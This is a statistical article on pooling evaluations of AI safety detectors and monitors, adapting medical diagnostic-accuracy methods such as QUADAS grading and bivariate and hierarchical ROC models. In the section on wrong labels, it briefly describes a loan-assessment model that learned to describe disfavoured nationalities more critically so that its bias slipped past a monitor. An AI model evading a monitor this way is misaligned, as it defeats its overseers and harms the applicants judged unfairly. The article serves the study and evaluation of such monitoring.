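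Pooling methods usually treat evaluations as independent, so that their errors tend to cancel out. Evaluations that share a dataset, a monitored model or a source of prompts can all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of k equally precise evaluations have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten evaluations with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent evaluations. Reviewers will seldom know the correlation, but the formula shows how quickly even a moderate one reduces the value of extra results.

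Smith and colleagues mention two papers that evaluate deception detection with MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. In one MASK example, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. Any doubt about whether such role-playing counts as deception applies to both papers, so their agreement does not resolve that doubt.

Datasets with different names can overlap. Fomin merged the Gandalf dataset into Mosscap because both use the same system prompts, in which a model has to protect a password. Reviewers should trace prompts to their original source and search for near-duplicates. They should also note when monitored models are fine-tuned from the same base model, since probes on them read similar activations.

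When several evaluations use the same dataset, the simplest remedy is to keep one result per dataset, chosen by a rule written down before anyone compares the results, such as taking the largest test. This discards data, but keeping every result requires a statistical model that accounts for the shared datasets, and there may be too few evaluations to fit one.

### Wrong labels

Some labels are doubtful because people disagree about what counts as unsafe. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be deliberate deception or a habit acquired in training, so one team might label it deceptive and another might not. The record should include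 each team's definition, because no formula can reconcile labels based on different definitions.

If the definition is clear and the labeller merely makes mistakes, reviewers can correct the observed rate of unsafe cases. Suppose a language model judge labels 12% of 1,000 agent runs as unsafe. On other runs that people have checked carefully, it labels 90% of the unsafe runs and 5% of the benign ones as unsafe. If θ is the true share of unsafe runs, then 0.12 = 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ), which gives

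θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR) = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.2%.

The sensitivity and FPR here are the judge's, not the detector's. This correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of 33%, so it would overstate the rate of any behaviour rarer than that.

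The same mistakes distort the detector's measured error rates. Of the 120 runs that the judge labels unsafe, about 46 are benign. A perfect detector would flag the other 74 and the 8 unsafe runs that the judge missed, so it would appear to have a sensitivity of 62% and an FPR of 0.9%.

Reviewers can correct these two rates with similar algebra, but only if the detector's mistakes are independent of the judge's, both among truly unsafe cases and among truly benign ones. Independence is doubtful when the detector and the judge are both language models given the same transcript. If both misclassify the same runs, the label errors can make the detector look better than it is.

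The precision of the corrected rate also depends on how precisely the judge's error rates are known. If they are estimated from 100 unsafe and 100 benign checked runs, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 8.2% is about 3% to 13%. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's false positive rate, so checking more benign runs would narrow the interval most.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

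The formula assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same in the checked sample as in the data being corrected. The share of unsafe cases may differ between the two, but the correction will be wrong if the unsafe or benign cases are harder to judge in one than in the other. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machines, the reviewers' FPR was 57.9% on the hardest cases, while the researchers assumed 5% to 10% for groups of clear cases. The researchers corrected each group separately and used a range of error rates. For the same reason, a judge checked on one model's answers may need checking again on another's, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes.

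The labeller also has to distinguish unsafe cases from benign ones reasonably well. If its sensitivity were 60% and its FPR 50%, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate would change the corrected rate by ten points. The corrected rate falls below zero whenever the observed rate is lower than the labeller's assumed FPR, which suggests that the assumed error rates don't fit the data or that the sample is too small.

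### Grading the risk of bias

Medical reviewers grade how far they can trust each result with a standard set of questions. The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* covers the selection of patients, the test under study, the reference standard (the method that determines who is really ill), and the flow of patients through the study. Most of its questions have an equivalent for detectors:

| Concern in QUADAS-2 | Question for a detector evaluation |
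|---|---|
| Random or consecutive sampling | Did the researchers sample cases from real use, or write and select them? |
| Separate recruitment of ill and healthy people | Did the unsafe and benign cases come from different sources? |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Did the researchers fix the threshold before seeing the test scores and labels? |
| Accuracy of the reference standard | How often are the labels wrong? |
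| Diagnosis made without knowing the test result | Could the labellers see the detector's scores? |
| Diagnosis for every patient | Did someone also label the cases that the detector did not flag? |
| Exclusions from the analysis | Did the researchers drop ambiguous cases or failed runs? |

Labelling unflagged cases is especially important for results from deployed detectors. If staff read only the flagged sessions, they can calculate precision but not sensitivity, because they don't know how many cases the detector missed. The QUADAS-2 question about the time between test and diagnosis hardly matters for detectors, because a stored transcript doesn't change.

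The question about the threshold deserves the most attention because tuning on the test data inflates results and is easy to overlook. A threshold is low risk if the researchers set it on separate data or kept a default, high risk if they chose it using the test labels, and unclear if they don't explain it. If the researchers used only the benign test cases to fix the FPR, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, reviewers can use the sensitivity but should not treat the FPR as a measured result.

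QUADAS-3, which the University of Bristol now recommends, grades each accuracy estimate instead of the whole study. This suits detector papers, which often report results at several kinds of threshold. Barrios and Barrios, for example, give accuracy at the default threshold and at the cutoff that worked best on the test cases. A reviewer can rate the first figure as having a low risk of bias from threshold choice and the second as having a high risk, and keep only the first.

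*Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* is an early review that used QUADAS-3. It covers a stain that reveals a mutation in bowel cancer. In the tool's section on the test itself, the reviewers rated 13 of 28 estimates as high risk and lacked the information to rate 5 more. Their main concerns included post hoc or poorly defined thresholds.

Reviewers sometimes weaken the question of whether a study set its threshold in advance. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*, which covers mental health questionnaires for adolescents, asked only whether a study had reported or determined a threshold. It argued that the original wording could not work for a questionnaire developed from scratch. But a study that tuned its cutoff on its own results would pass the new version. Most AI detectors are also new, but their developers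 can still set a threshold on separate data, so reviewers don't need to drop the original question.

Grading depends on what papers disclose, which separate reporting guidelines cover. Researchers who follow the STARD 2015 checklist, available from the EQUATOR Network, define their cutoffs, give reasons for them and state whether they were prespecified or exploratory. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is a version for AI-based medical tests. Its protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, lists scans, pathology slides and health records as typical data, so researchers who test safety detectors would have to adapt the guideline.

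## Pooling sensitivity and specificity together

A reviewer who has collected the four counts from each evaluation could add up each count across evaluations or average the rates. Either method can give a badly wrong estimate of the detector's performance, even when every evaluation is sound, as an invented example shows.

Six teams each test the same monitor on 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 benign runs from the same source. Only their thresholds differ, so all six operating points lie on one ROC curve, where logit(sensitivity) = 3 + logit(FPR).

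| Evaluation | Unsafe flagged (of 1,000) | Benign flagged (of 1,000) | Logit sensitivity | Logit FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 924 | 378 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 881 | 269 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 731 | 119 | 1 | −2 |
| D | 500 | 47 | 0 | −3 |
| E | 269 | 18 | −1 | −4 |
| F | 119 | 7 | −2 | −5 |

The counts are expected values rounded to whole runs, so they contain no chance error. At every threshold, the odds of a flag are e³, or about 20, times as high for an unsafe run as for a benign one.

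### What simple averages get wrong

Across the six evaluations, the monitor flags 3,424 of 6,000 unsafe runs and 838 of 6,000 benign ones, for a sensitivity of 57% at an FPR of 14%. Averaging the six pairs of rates gives the same figures because the evaluations are equally large. But at an FPR of 14%, the monitor's actual sensitivity is about 77%. The average is 20 points too low because the ROC curve bows upward.

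Adding counts can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose only teams B and E had tested the monitor, B with 1,000 unsafe and 100 benign runs and E with 100 unsafe and 1,000 benign runs. At the same thresholds as before, the totals would give a sensitivity of 83% at an FPR of 4%, while the curve gives a sensitivity of 46% at that FPR. The totals are too high because most of the unsafe runs come from B, which set a low threshold, and most of the benign runs come from E, which set a high one. If the two teams swapped datasets, the totals would give a sensitivity of 32% at an FPR of 25%, and the monitor would look barely better than chance.

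Meta-analysts usually give more weight to more precise results, but doing this separately for each rate makes the result in the original example worse. The sampling variance of a logit is roughly 1/flagged + 1/unflagged, so evaluation A, with 378 false alarms, gets about 34 times as much weight in the average FPR as evaluation F, with 7. Evaluation D gets the most weight in the average sensitivity. The weighted averages are a sensitivity of 55% and an FPR of 22%, but the curve gives a sensitivity of 85% at that FPR.

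With equal weights, the average logits correspond to a sensitivity of 60% at an FPR of 7%. This point does lie on the curve, because the curve is a straight line on the logit scale and the average of points on a line is also on the line. But no team ran the monitor at this point, and the point's position depends on which thresholds the teams chose. Leaving out evaluation F would move the point to a sensitivity of 71% at an FPR of 11%, although the monitor would be the same.

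### The bivariate model

Medical reviewers usually pool sensitivity and specificity with the bivariate model, which keeps each study's two rates together as a pair. In *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures*, Reitsma, Glas and colleagues (2005) proposed it for tests of diagnostic accuracy. Their version treats the observed logits as normally distributed around the true ones, which requires large counts. Chu and Cole (2006), in *Bivariate meta-analysis of sensitivity and specificity with sparse data*, replaced this approximation with the exact distribution of the counts.

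The exact version has two levels. Within evaluation i, the counts follow binomial distributions:

true positivesᵢ ~ Binomial(unsafe casesᵢ, sensitivityᵢ)

true negativesᵢ ~ Binomial(benign casesᵢ, specificityᵢ)

Between evaluations, the true rates vary too. The model assumes that the pairs (logit sensitivityᵢ, logit specificityᵢ) follow a bivariate normal distribution, which is a bell curve in two dimensions. Five parameters describe it:

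| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | Mean logit sensitivity | 0.42 |
| μ₂ | Mean logit specificity | 2.58 |
| σ₁² | Variance of the true logit sensitivities | 3.0 |
| σ₂² | Variance of the true logit specificities | 3.0 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two | −1 |

The variances here use the usual divisor, one less than the number of evaluations. Maximum likelihood, the most common fitting method, divides by the full number and would give about 2.5.

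Converting the two means back to proportions with e^μ/(1+e^μ) gives the summary point, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 93%. The equal-weight average of the logits gives the same point, so the model alone does not solve the problem of mixed thresholds. However, it estimates how far the evaluations spread around the point and in which direction, which a plain average leaves out.

The summary point's FPR of 7% is a median, so under the model, half of all similar evaluations would have a true FPR below it. The mean FPR of the six evaluations is higher, at 14%, because a few with low thresholds produce most of the false alarms. Someone budgeting for reviewers across several deployments would need the mean.

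The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ are hard to judge on the logit scale. *Evidence Synthesis of Diagnostic Test Accuracy for Decision Making* (Derezea, Ades and colleagues, 2024), a technical guide written for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, translates them into ranges. If the median sensitivity is 60%, a standard deviation of 0.2 means that the true sensitivity lies between 50% and 69% in 95% of studies. With a standard deviation of 1, the range is 17% to 91%. In the six-evaluation example, the standard deviation is 1.74 and the range is about 5% to 98%. For a median FPR of 1%, a standard deviation of 1 gives a range of 0.14% to 6.7%. That difference could determine whether reviewers can handle the alerts.

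The correlation ρ is usually negative, because a lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. (Some papers model FPR instead of specificity, which flips the sign of ρ but changes nothing else.) When ρ is −1, as in the example, an evaluation's specificity determines its sensitivity exactly, so all the evaluations lie on one ROC curve, as expected from a pure threshold effect.

Results from real studies rarely fit this pattern so closely. Derezea and colleagues fitted the model to 45 studies in which dentists looked for early tooth decay on X-rays. Each dentist decided what counted as decay, so the threshold was implicit and varied, much as it does when different teams write prompts for a language model monitor. The standard deviations were 1.27 for logit sensitivity and 1.72 for logit specificity, similar to those in the example. However, the correlation was only −0.52, with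 a 95% interval from −0.75 to −0.20, so different thresholds could not explain all the variation.

A negative correlation between sensitivity and specificity does not prove that the thresholds differed. Derezea and colleagues pooled 19 studies of a blood test for heart failure that all used a cutoff of about 100 ng/L, and estimated a correlation of −0.49, though the interval included zero. They mention differences in setting, study quality and patients as possible reasons. For AI detectors, threshold drift is another possible reason, because a rise in all scores at a fixed threshold has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

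### How much each evaluation counts

For logit sensitivity, an evaluation's weight in the summary point is approximately 1/(σ₁² + s²), where σ₁² is the variance between evaluations and s² is the evaluation's sampling variance. Suppose one evaluation has 20 unsafe cases, another has 1,000, and both measure a sensitivity of 80%. If σ₁² is 3, the large evaluation gets only about 10% more weight than the small one. If σ₁² is 0.1, it gets about four times as much.

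This is fair to the team that labelled 1,000 cases. When true sensitivity varies this much, even a perfect measurement describes only one of many possible settings, and a second setting adds more information about the average than more cases from the first.

The binomial level assumes that cases are independent and labels are correct. With a correlation of 0.1 between episodes from the same scenario, the 700 SHADE-Arena episodes would provide about as much information as 120 independent ones. The model would overestimate the result's precision and count the extra scatter as differences between evaluations.

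### The confidence region and the prediction region

The confidence region around the summary point shows where the average operating point could plausibly be, given the number of evaluations. The prediction region, also drawn around the summary point, shows where the true operating point of a new, similar evaluation is likely to fall. As evaluations accumulate, the confidence region shrinks towards a single point, but the prediction region can't become smaller than the variation between evaluations.

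For one rate at a time, the approximate 95% confidence interval on the logit scale is μ̂ ± 1.96·SE, where SE is the standard error of the mean. The prediction interval that Riley, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies*, give for k studies is

μ̂ ± t · √(σ̂² + SE²),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. It is larger than 1.96 when k is small, to allow for uncertainty about σ². For sensitivity in the example, the two formulas give:

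| | 6 evaluations | 60 evaluations with the same mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 27% to 86% | 49% to 70% |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.8% to 99.6% | 4% to 98% |

With ten times as many evaluations, reviewers would know the average much more precisely, but they could predict the next result hardly any better.

Separate confidence intervals for sensitivity and FPR ignore the correlation between them. In the example, the curve gives a sensitivity of less than 30% at an FPR of 2%. But the separate intervals, 27% to 86% for sensitivity and 2% to 23% for FPR, might suggest that a sensitivity of 86% is possible at that FPR. *A Unified Method for Improved Inference in Random-effects Meta-analysis* (2017) therefore recommends reporting a joint region instead.

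On the logit scale, each joint region is an ellipse around the summary point. In large pools, its 95% boundary contains the points x that satisfy

(x − μ̂)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − μ̂) = 5.99.

For the confidence region, V is the covariance matrix of the two estimated means. For the prediction region, V also includes the between-evaluation variances and covariance. Converting the ellipse to proportions bends it, particularly near 0% and 100%. In the example, the correlation of −1 flattens both ellipses into segments of the ROC curve. The formula is reliable only with many evaluations. Derezea and colleagues also warn that it can perform poorly when the summary sensitivity or specificity is very close to 100%, where developers usually want a detector's specificity to be.

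A developer can also use the joint prediction to estimate the probability that a detector will meet its requirements in a new evaluation. Suppose a detector is useful only if it catches at least 80% of unsafe runs at an FPR of at most 5%. If we take the example's means and variances as exact and treat the two rates as independent, the probability that a new evaluation meets both requirements is about 12%. The true probability is zero, because the curve reaches a sensitivity of only 51% at an FPR of 5%.

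Riley and colleagues applied this approach to 11 studies of an ear thermometer in 2,323 children. The studies used the same brand of thermometer, the same threshold of 38.0 °C and the same reference, a rectal temperature of at least 38.0 °C. The summary sensitivity was 65% (95% interval 51% to 77%), and the summary specificity was 98%. But the prediction interval for sensitivity in a new population ran from 21% to 94%, and the probability that both sensitivity and specificity would exceed 80% in that population was 0.19. The researchers therefore saw little evidence that the ear thermometer could replace the rectal one.

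Adding up the counts from these 11 studies gives almost the same summary point, a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%. The studies all used the same threshold, so there is little bias from mixing thresholds. But the usual interval around this sensitivity would be 62% to 67%, calculated as if all the children had come from one population. Sensitivity actually ranged from 26% to 97% across the studies.

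### Fitting the model and handling zeros

The software finds the five estimates by searching, because no formula gives them directly from the counts. For each set of trial parameter values, it calculates how probable each evaluation's counts would be, averaging over the true rates the evaluation might have. It then multiplies these probabilities across evaluations and searches for the parameter values that make the product largest.

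The exact model is a standard mixed-effects logistic regression, so reviewers don't need special software. In R, they can use the glmer function from the lme4 package, with two rows per evaluation, one for the unsafe cases and one for the benign cases. MetaDTA runs the same analysis from a web page. Stata has the metandi and metadta commands, and SAS has the NLMIXED procedure. *Code for undertaking meta-analysis* (Takwoingi, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2023), a supplement to the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical tests, provides ready-made code.

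Reviewers should check which version of the model a program fits, because the exact version accepts zero counts as they are, while the mada package in R, which Shim used, needs the 0.5 correction. In the thermometer data, one study had 12 children without fever and no false positives. The correction would raise its FPR from 0 to 0.5/13, or 3.8%. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of no false positives among 12 children is 54% if the true FPR is 5% and 89% if it is 1%, so the zero count favours a low FPR but does not rule out a moderate one.

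The approximate version is biased even when no count is zero. A monitor that catches 19 of 20 unsafe runs has an estimated sampling variance of 1/19 + 1/1, or 1.05. A monitor that catches 16 of 20 has a variance of 0.31, so it gets more weight even though both evaluations are the same size. Giving less weight to better results pulls the summary down. *Multivariate random effects meta-analysis of diagnostic tests with multiple thresholds* (Hamza, Arends and colleagues, 2009) describes simulations in which the binomial version generally performed much better.

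### What breaks with few evaluations

The exact model often fails when there are few evaluations, as there usually will be for AI detectors. Five evaluations provide only ten rates for estimating five parameters, of which the correlation is the hardest to estimate. If sensitivity and specificity were unrelated, their correlation across five evaluations would still be above 0.88 or below −0.88 about one time in 20, even without sampling error in the rates.

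*Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies* (Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues, 2015) describes two typical cases in which software could not fit the bivariate model, even after many attempts with different starting values. The first was a set of seven studies of CT scans for appendicitis, with 1,060 patients, in which four studies had a specificity of 100%. The likelihood was nearly flat, so the data supported a range of positive and negative covariances almost equally well. The second was a set of six studies of CT scans for a wrist fracture. Only 44 of the 211 patients had the fracture, every study had a specificity of 100%, and five had a sensitivity of 100%.

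The researchers then simulated pools of 5, 10 and 20 studies, with 20 to 200 people in each study. They fitted an equivalent form of the bivariate model, and fits failed more often with fewer studies, fewer ill people and more accurate tests. Many successful fits put the correlation at exactly −1 or, much less often, +1. In a small pool, an estimate of −1 is therefore weak evidence of a pure threshold effect, because it may only mean that there was too little data to estimate the correlation. When differences in threshold do explain everything, as in the six-evaluation example, the software may stop with an error because the true correlation is at the limit of what the model allows.

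When the full model fails, Takwoingi and colleagues recommend pooling sensitivity and specificity in two separate logistic models, each with its own variance between studies. This is equivalent to setting ρ to zero. The summary point usually changes little. In Shim's 13 prostate cancer studies, separate pooling gave a sensitivity of 86.2% and a specificity of 48.4%, compared with 86.3% and 48.3% from the bivariate model. Each model still allows for variation between studies, so a precise result can't dominate one rate as it did in the weighted average above. However, reviewers can no longer draw joint regions or calculate the probability that a detector will meet both of a developer's requirements.

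Dropping the variance terms as well makes the model easier to fit, but is safe only if the true rates barely differ between evaluations. When Takwoingi and colleagues simulated studies whose true accuracy varied, the 95% intervals from such fixed-effect models contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Detectors' error rates vary so much between datasets and attack families that reviewers could seldom justify this simplification.

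A model can converge without being right. *Structural equation modelling--based meta-analytic model for diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2026) tested models on simulated pools in which extreme results were more common than in a normal distribution. The exact bivariate model converged in 84.4% to 86.3% of the pools. The approximate version converged in all of them because it solves an easier problem.

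Resampling doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Robust bootstrap methods for meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2026) compared several bootstrap methods with the standard models. The methods differed most when sensitivity was 95%, specificity was 99% and there were only five studies. In one comparison under those conditions, the paper's proposed bootstrap method had the largest errors. A developer aiming for a 1% FPR is aiming for 99% specificity, so small pools of strict detectors are likely to be among the hardest to analyse.

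### Priors as a substitute for data

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each parameter, which describes how plausible its values are before anyone sees the data. Derezea and colleagues recommend this approach for small pools, since a reasonable prior keeps the estimates from reaching impossible values when the data contain little information. Bayesian software such as Stan, JAGS or WinBUGS often gives usable results where maximum likelihood fails.

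The priors for σ₁ and σ₂ matter most. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) gives this bell curve a standard deviation of 1, so σ has a 5% probability of exceeding 1.96. With a standard deviation of 0.51, σ has a 5% probability of exceeding 1.

The stricter prior might suit evaluations that all used the same threshold rule on similar data. It would be a poor choice for the six-evaluation example, where σ is 1.74, because it assigns a probability of less than 0.1% to values that high. With only six evaluations, the prior would pull the estimates of σ down and make the prediction region too small. Reviewers can judge a prior by converting it into a range of sensitivities, as Derezea and colleagues do, and asking whether evaluations could differ by that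 much.

The prior for ρ can also use outside knowledge. If different readers or prompts clearly apply different thresholds, Derezea and colleagues consider it reasonable to allow only correlations from −0.5 to −1 between sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers can simplify further by setting ρ to −1 and making the two variances equal. All evaluations then lie on one symmetric ROC curve, which reviewers can estimate from even a single evaluation. But this assumes that every difference between evaluations comes from the threshold, and reviewers often want to find out whether that is true.

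A strong prior can determine the result by itself. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a related hierarchical model to average a model's accuracy over several tasks. In its simulated example, model B is slightly better than model A on a task with 200 questions and equally good on two much larger tasks. An ordinary bootstrap could not distinguish the models, while the hierarchical model correctly favoured B.

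However, the priors carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and were centred on an accuracy of 50% for A and 52.5% for B. If both models had answered the same number of questions correctly on every task, the estimated gap would still have been about 1.2 percentage points in B's favour, almost the same as with the actual data. Reviewers of detectors should therefore publish their priors and repeat the analysis with weaker ones. If the conclusion changes, the evaluation data are not enough to settle the question.

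### When a summary point has a meaning

A summary point is useful to a developer only if the evaluations share a threshold rule. JBI, which publishes guidance for health reviewers, tells them to estimate a summary sensitivity and specificity when all the studies used the same threshold. Derezea and colleagues would also do so for tests that give a yes or no with little room for interpretation. The ear thermometer studies qualify. The six-evaluation example does not, because six teams chose the thresholds and nobody could set a detector to the average of their choices.

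AI detectors can follow the same threshold rule with different numerical thresholds. Two teams that train their own probes and use a threshold of 0.5 may be running them at very different operating points, because the meaning of a 0.5 score depends on each probe's training data. A rule such as "flag 5% of separate benign runs" is comparable across probes, guard models and language model monitors. A guard model's built-in verdict is also comparable across datasets if all the teams used the same version. Verdicts from monitors with different prompts have implicit thresholds, like the dentists' readings.

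If the shared rule is a target FPR, the summary FPR shows how well the thresholds carried over to new data. For example, with thresholds set to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, the MTK jailbreak detector's FPRs on ToxicChat average about 21% across the four chat models (averaged on the logit scale). The four results are not independent because they use the same prompts, but the average still shows how far this calibration missed its target.

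If every team set its threshold using the benign test cases, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did for a 1% FPR, the measured specificity has almost no variance, and its correlation with sensitivity can't be estimated. Reviewers should then pool only the sensitivities, with one mean and one variance, and report the result as the sensitivity at an FPR of 1% on the test data. This requires estimating two parameters instead of five, so it can work with fewer evaluations.

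When the rules differ, reviewers can pool only the largest group of evaluations that share a rule, though this may leave too few to analyse. Alternatively, they can keep all the evaluations and estimate a summary curve instead of a point, which works best when papers report results at several thresholds.

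## Estimating a whole curve from many thresholds

A summary ROC curve shows how much sensitivity a detector gains as its FPR rises, even when the evaluations follow different threshold rules. Reviewers can draw one from a single operating point per evaluation if they make an assumption about how the teams chose their thresholds. They can check that assumption if they have several points per evaluation.

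### The hierarchical summary ROC model

In 2001, Rutter and Gatsonis proposed a model in which every study has its own ROC curve and the published result is one point on it. In the notation of Harbord and Whiting (2009), in *metandi*, it describes the log odds that the test is positive, or here that the detector flags a case:

logit P(flag) = (θ + αx) · exp(−βx)

Here x is +1/2 for an unsafe case and −1/2 for a benign one. Substituting these values gives one equation for each error rate:

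logit(sensitivity) = e^(−β/2) · (θ + α/2)

logit(FPR) = e^(β/2) · (θ − α/2)

Increasing the threshold parameter θ raises both sensitivity and FPR. θ goes up when a team lowers the score threshold, and it is measured in log odds, not in the detector's own units. The accuracy parameter α sets how far apart the two rates are. When the shape parameter β is zero, α is logit(sensitivity) minus logit(FPR), and θ is the average of the two logits.

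In the six invented evaluations of the previous section, β is 0 and α is 3 for every team. Only θ varies, from 1 in evaluation A to −3.5 in evaluation F.

Eliminating θ from the two equations gives the ROC curve:

logit(sensitivity) = e^(−β/2) · α + e^(−β) · logit(FPR)

On the logit scale this is a straight line with slope e^(−β). With α fixed at 3, changing β has these effects:

| Shape β | Slope | Sensitivity at 1% FPR | At 10% FPR | At 50% FPR |
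|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.65 | 2% | 56% | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 39% | 73% | 91% |

The curve's shape matters most at low false positive rates, where developers usually want to run a detector, but it is hard to estimate. Harbord and Whiting fitted the model to 17 studies of a scan that looks for cancer in the lymph nodes and estimated the shape parameter β at 0.94, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 2.07. If α stays at its estimated mean, the ends of that interval imply sensitivities of 4% and 55% at an FPR of 1%.

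### The bivariate model in other parameters

Across evaluations, θ and α vary independently, each following a normal distribution. All evaluations share one β, because a single point doesn't determine the slope of the line through it. The model therefore has five parameters, as many as the bivariate model. *A unification of models for meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Harbord, Deeks and colleagues, 2007) shows that the two models are identical whenever the reviewer adds no covariates, meaning variables that describe the evaluations, such as the type of detector.

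The reason is visible in the equations above. Once β is fixed, logit sensitivity and logit FPR are both weighted sums of two normal variables, so together they follow a bivariate normal distribution. Derezea and colleagues list the conversions. In the symbols of the previous section, where μ₂ and ρ refer to specificity and Λ is the mean of α, they are:

β = ln(σ₂/σ₁)

Λ = √(σ₂/σ₁) · μ₁ + √(σ₁/σ₂) · μ₂

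variance of α = 2σ₁σ₂(1 + ρ)

variance of θ = ½σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

For the six evaluations, β = 0 because the variances are equal, the means add up to Λ = 3, and the variance of α is zero because the correlation is −1. The variance of α is useful to report because it measures differences between evaluations that are not explained by movement along a shared curve.

The formulas for β and Λ do not contain the correlation ρ. Harbord (2005), in *Meta-analysis of studies of diagnostic accuracy*, points out that reviewers can therefore get the summary curve by pooling sensitivity and specificity separately. This helps with small pools, where the software often cannot estimate ρ.

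It also means the curve can look convincing when there is no trade-off in the data. If someone shuffled the six FPRs among the six teams, separate pooling would give exactly the same curve, although the shuffled points would no longer lie along it. The difference would show only in the variance of α, which would rise from zero to about 6 if the shuffle removed the correlation. A reviewer who publishes a summary curve should therefore plot the individual results around it.

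Curves of this kind have two other limits. Derezea and colleagues draw the curve only across the range of FPRs in the data, so evaluations with FPRs between 5% and 40% would not give an estimate of sensitivity at 1%. The model also does not use the numerical thresholds, so a developer can read off the expected sensitivity at an FPR of 5% but still has to find the threshold that produces this FPR on local benign cases.

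### One fit, several curves

A fitted bivariate model supports other curves besides the Rutter-Gatsonis curve. Hamza and colleagues explain why by giving each study a straight line on the logit scale, with a shared slope and its own height. This description needs six parameters: the slope, the mean and variance of the heights, the mean and variance of the logit FPRs, and the covariance between height and logit FPR. One operating point per study is enough to estimate only five, so the reviewer must make an assumption about the sixth.

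The right summary is the ordinary regression of logit sensitivity on logit FPR if a study's FPR is unrelated to the height of its curve, and the regression of logit FPR on logit sensitivity if its sensitivity is unrelated to that height. The slope of the Rutter-Gatsonis line is the geometric mean of the slopes of these two regression lines, plotted on the same axes. Hamza and colleagues compare five summary curves, and the two regressions are always the most extreme.

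They fitted the bivariate model to 29 studies that used needle samples to diagnose breast cancer. The sensitivities below follow from the intercepts and slopes they report:

| Summary curve | Sensitivity at 1% FPR | At 5% FPR | At 20% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity regressed on FPR | 83% | 86% | 88% | 0.882 |
| Rutter-Gatsonis | 70% | 84% | 92% | 0.935 |
| FPR regressed on sensitivity | 6% | 72% | 99% | 0.955 |

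All three curves pass through the same summary point, at an FPR of about 7%, and the one-point data give no reason to prefer any of them. The curve with the largest area has by far the lowest sensitivity at an FPR of 1%. In another dataset, from ten studies of a questionnaire about alcohol problems, the areas for patients outside primary care ranged only from 0.886 to 0.902. The correlation between logit sensitivity and logit FPR was 0.82 there, compared with 0.22 in the breast cancer studies. When the correlation is perfect, as in the six evaluations, all the curves coincide.

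Derezea and colleagues note that the Rutter-Gatsonis curve is the most common choice and see an advantage in its treating sensitivity and specificity alike. For AI detectors, how teams set thresholds may be a better guide to choosing a curve. If they set thresholds on benign cases to reach FPR targets chosen in advance, the FPR is probably only weakly related to the height of the curve, which favours regressing sensitivity on FPR. This reasoning fails if teams with weak detectors accept more false alarms to keep sensitivity up, a possibility that Hamza and colleagues also raise for medical studies.

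Both regressions can produce a line on which sensitivity falls as FPR rises. This happens when sensitivity and specificity are positively correlated across studies, which Hamza and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice. But in Harbord and Whiting's lymph node example, the estimated correlation was +0.24, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.83. The Rutter-Gatsonis curve rises even when the correlation is positive, because its slope is a ratio of two standard deviations and is therefore positive.

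### Using every reported threshold

Two or more points from the same evaluation show the slope directly, if the curve has a simple enough shape. The straight line on the logit scale follows from a particular shape of the scores. If benign scores have a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) with centre m₀ and spread s₀, and unsafe scores have centre m₁ and spread s₁, then at threshold t

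logit(FPR) = (m₀ − t)/s₀ and logit(sensitivity) = (m₁ − t)/s₁.

Eliminating t gives a line with slope s₀/s₁. The slope is below 1 when unsafe scores are more spread out than benign ones.

The multiple-threshold model of Hamza and colleagues assumes this straight line but requires only ordered categories that mean the same thing in every study, such as "malignant", "suspect" and "benign", rather than numerical thresholds. The logit FPR at each category boundary has its own mean, and each study deviates from these means by normally distributed amounts. Studies that merged two categories can still be included, but the model would have too many parameters if there were many distinct thresholds.

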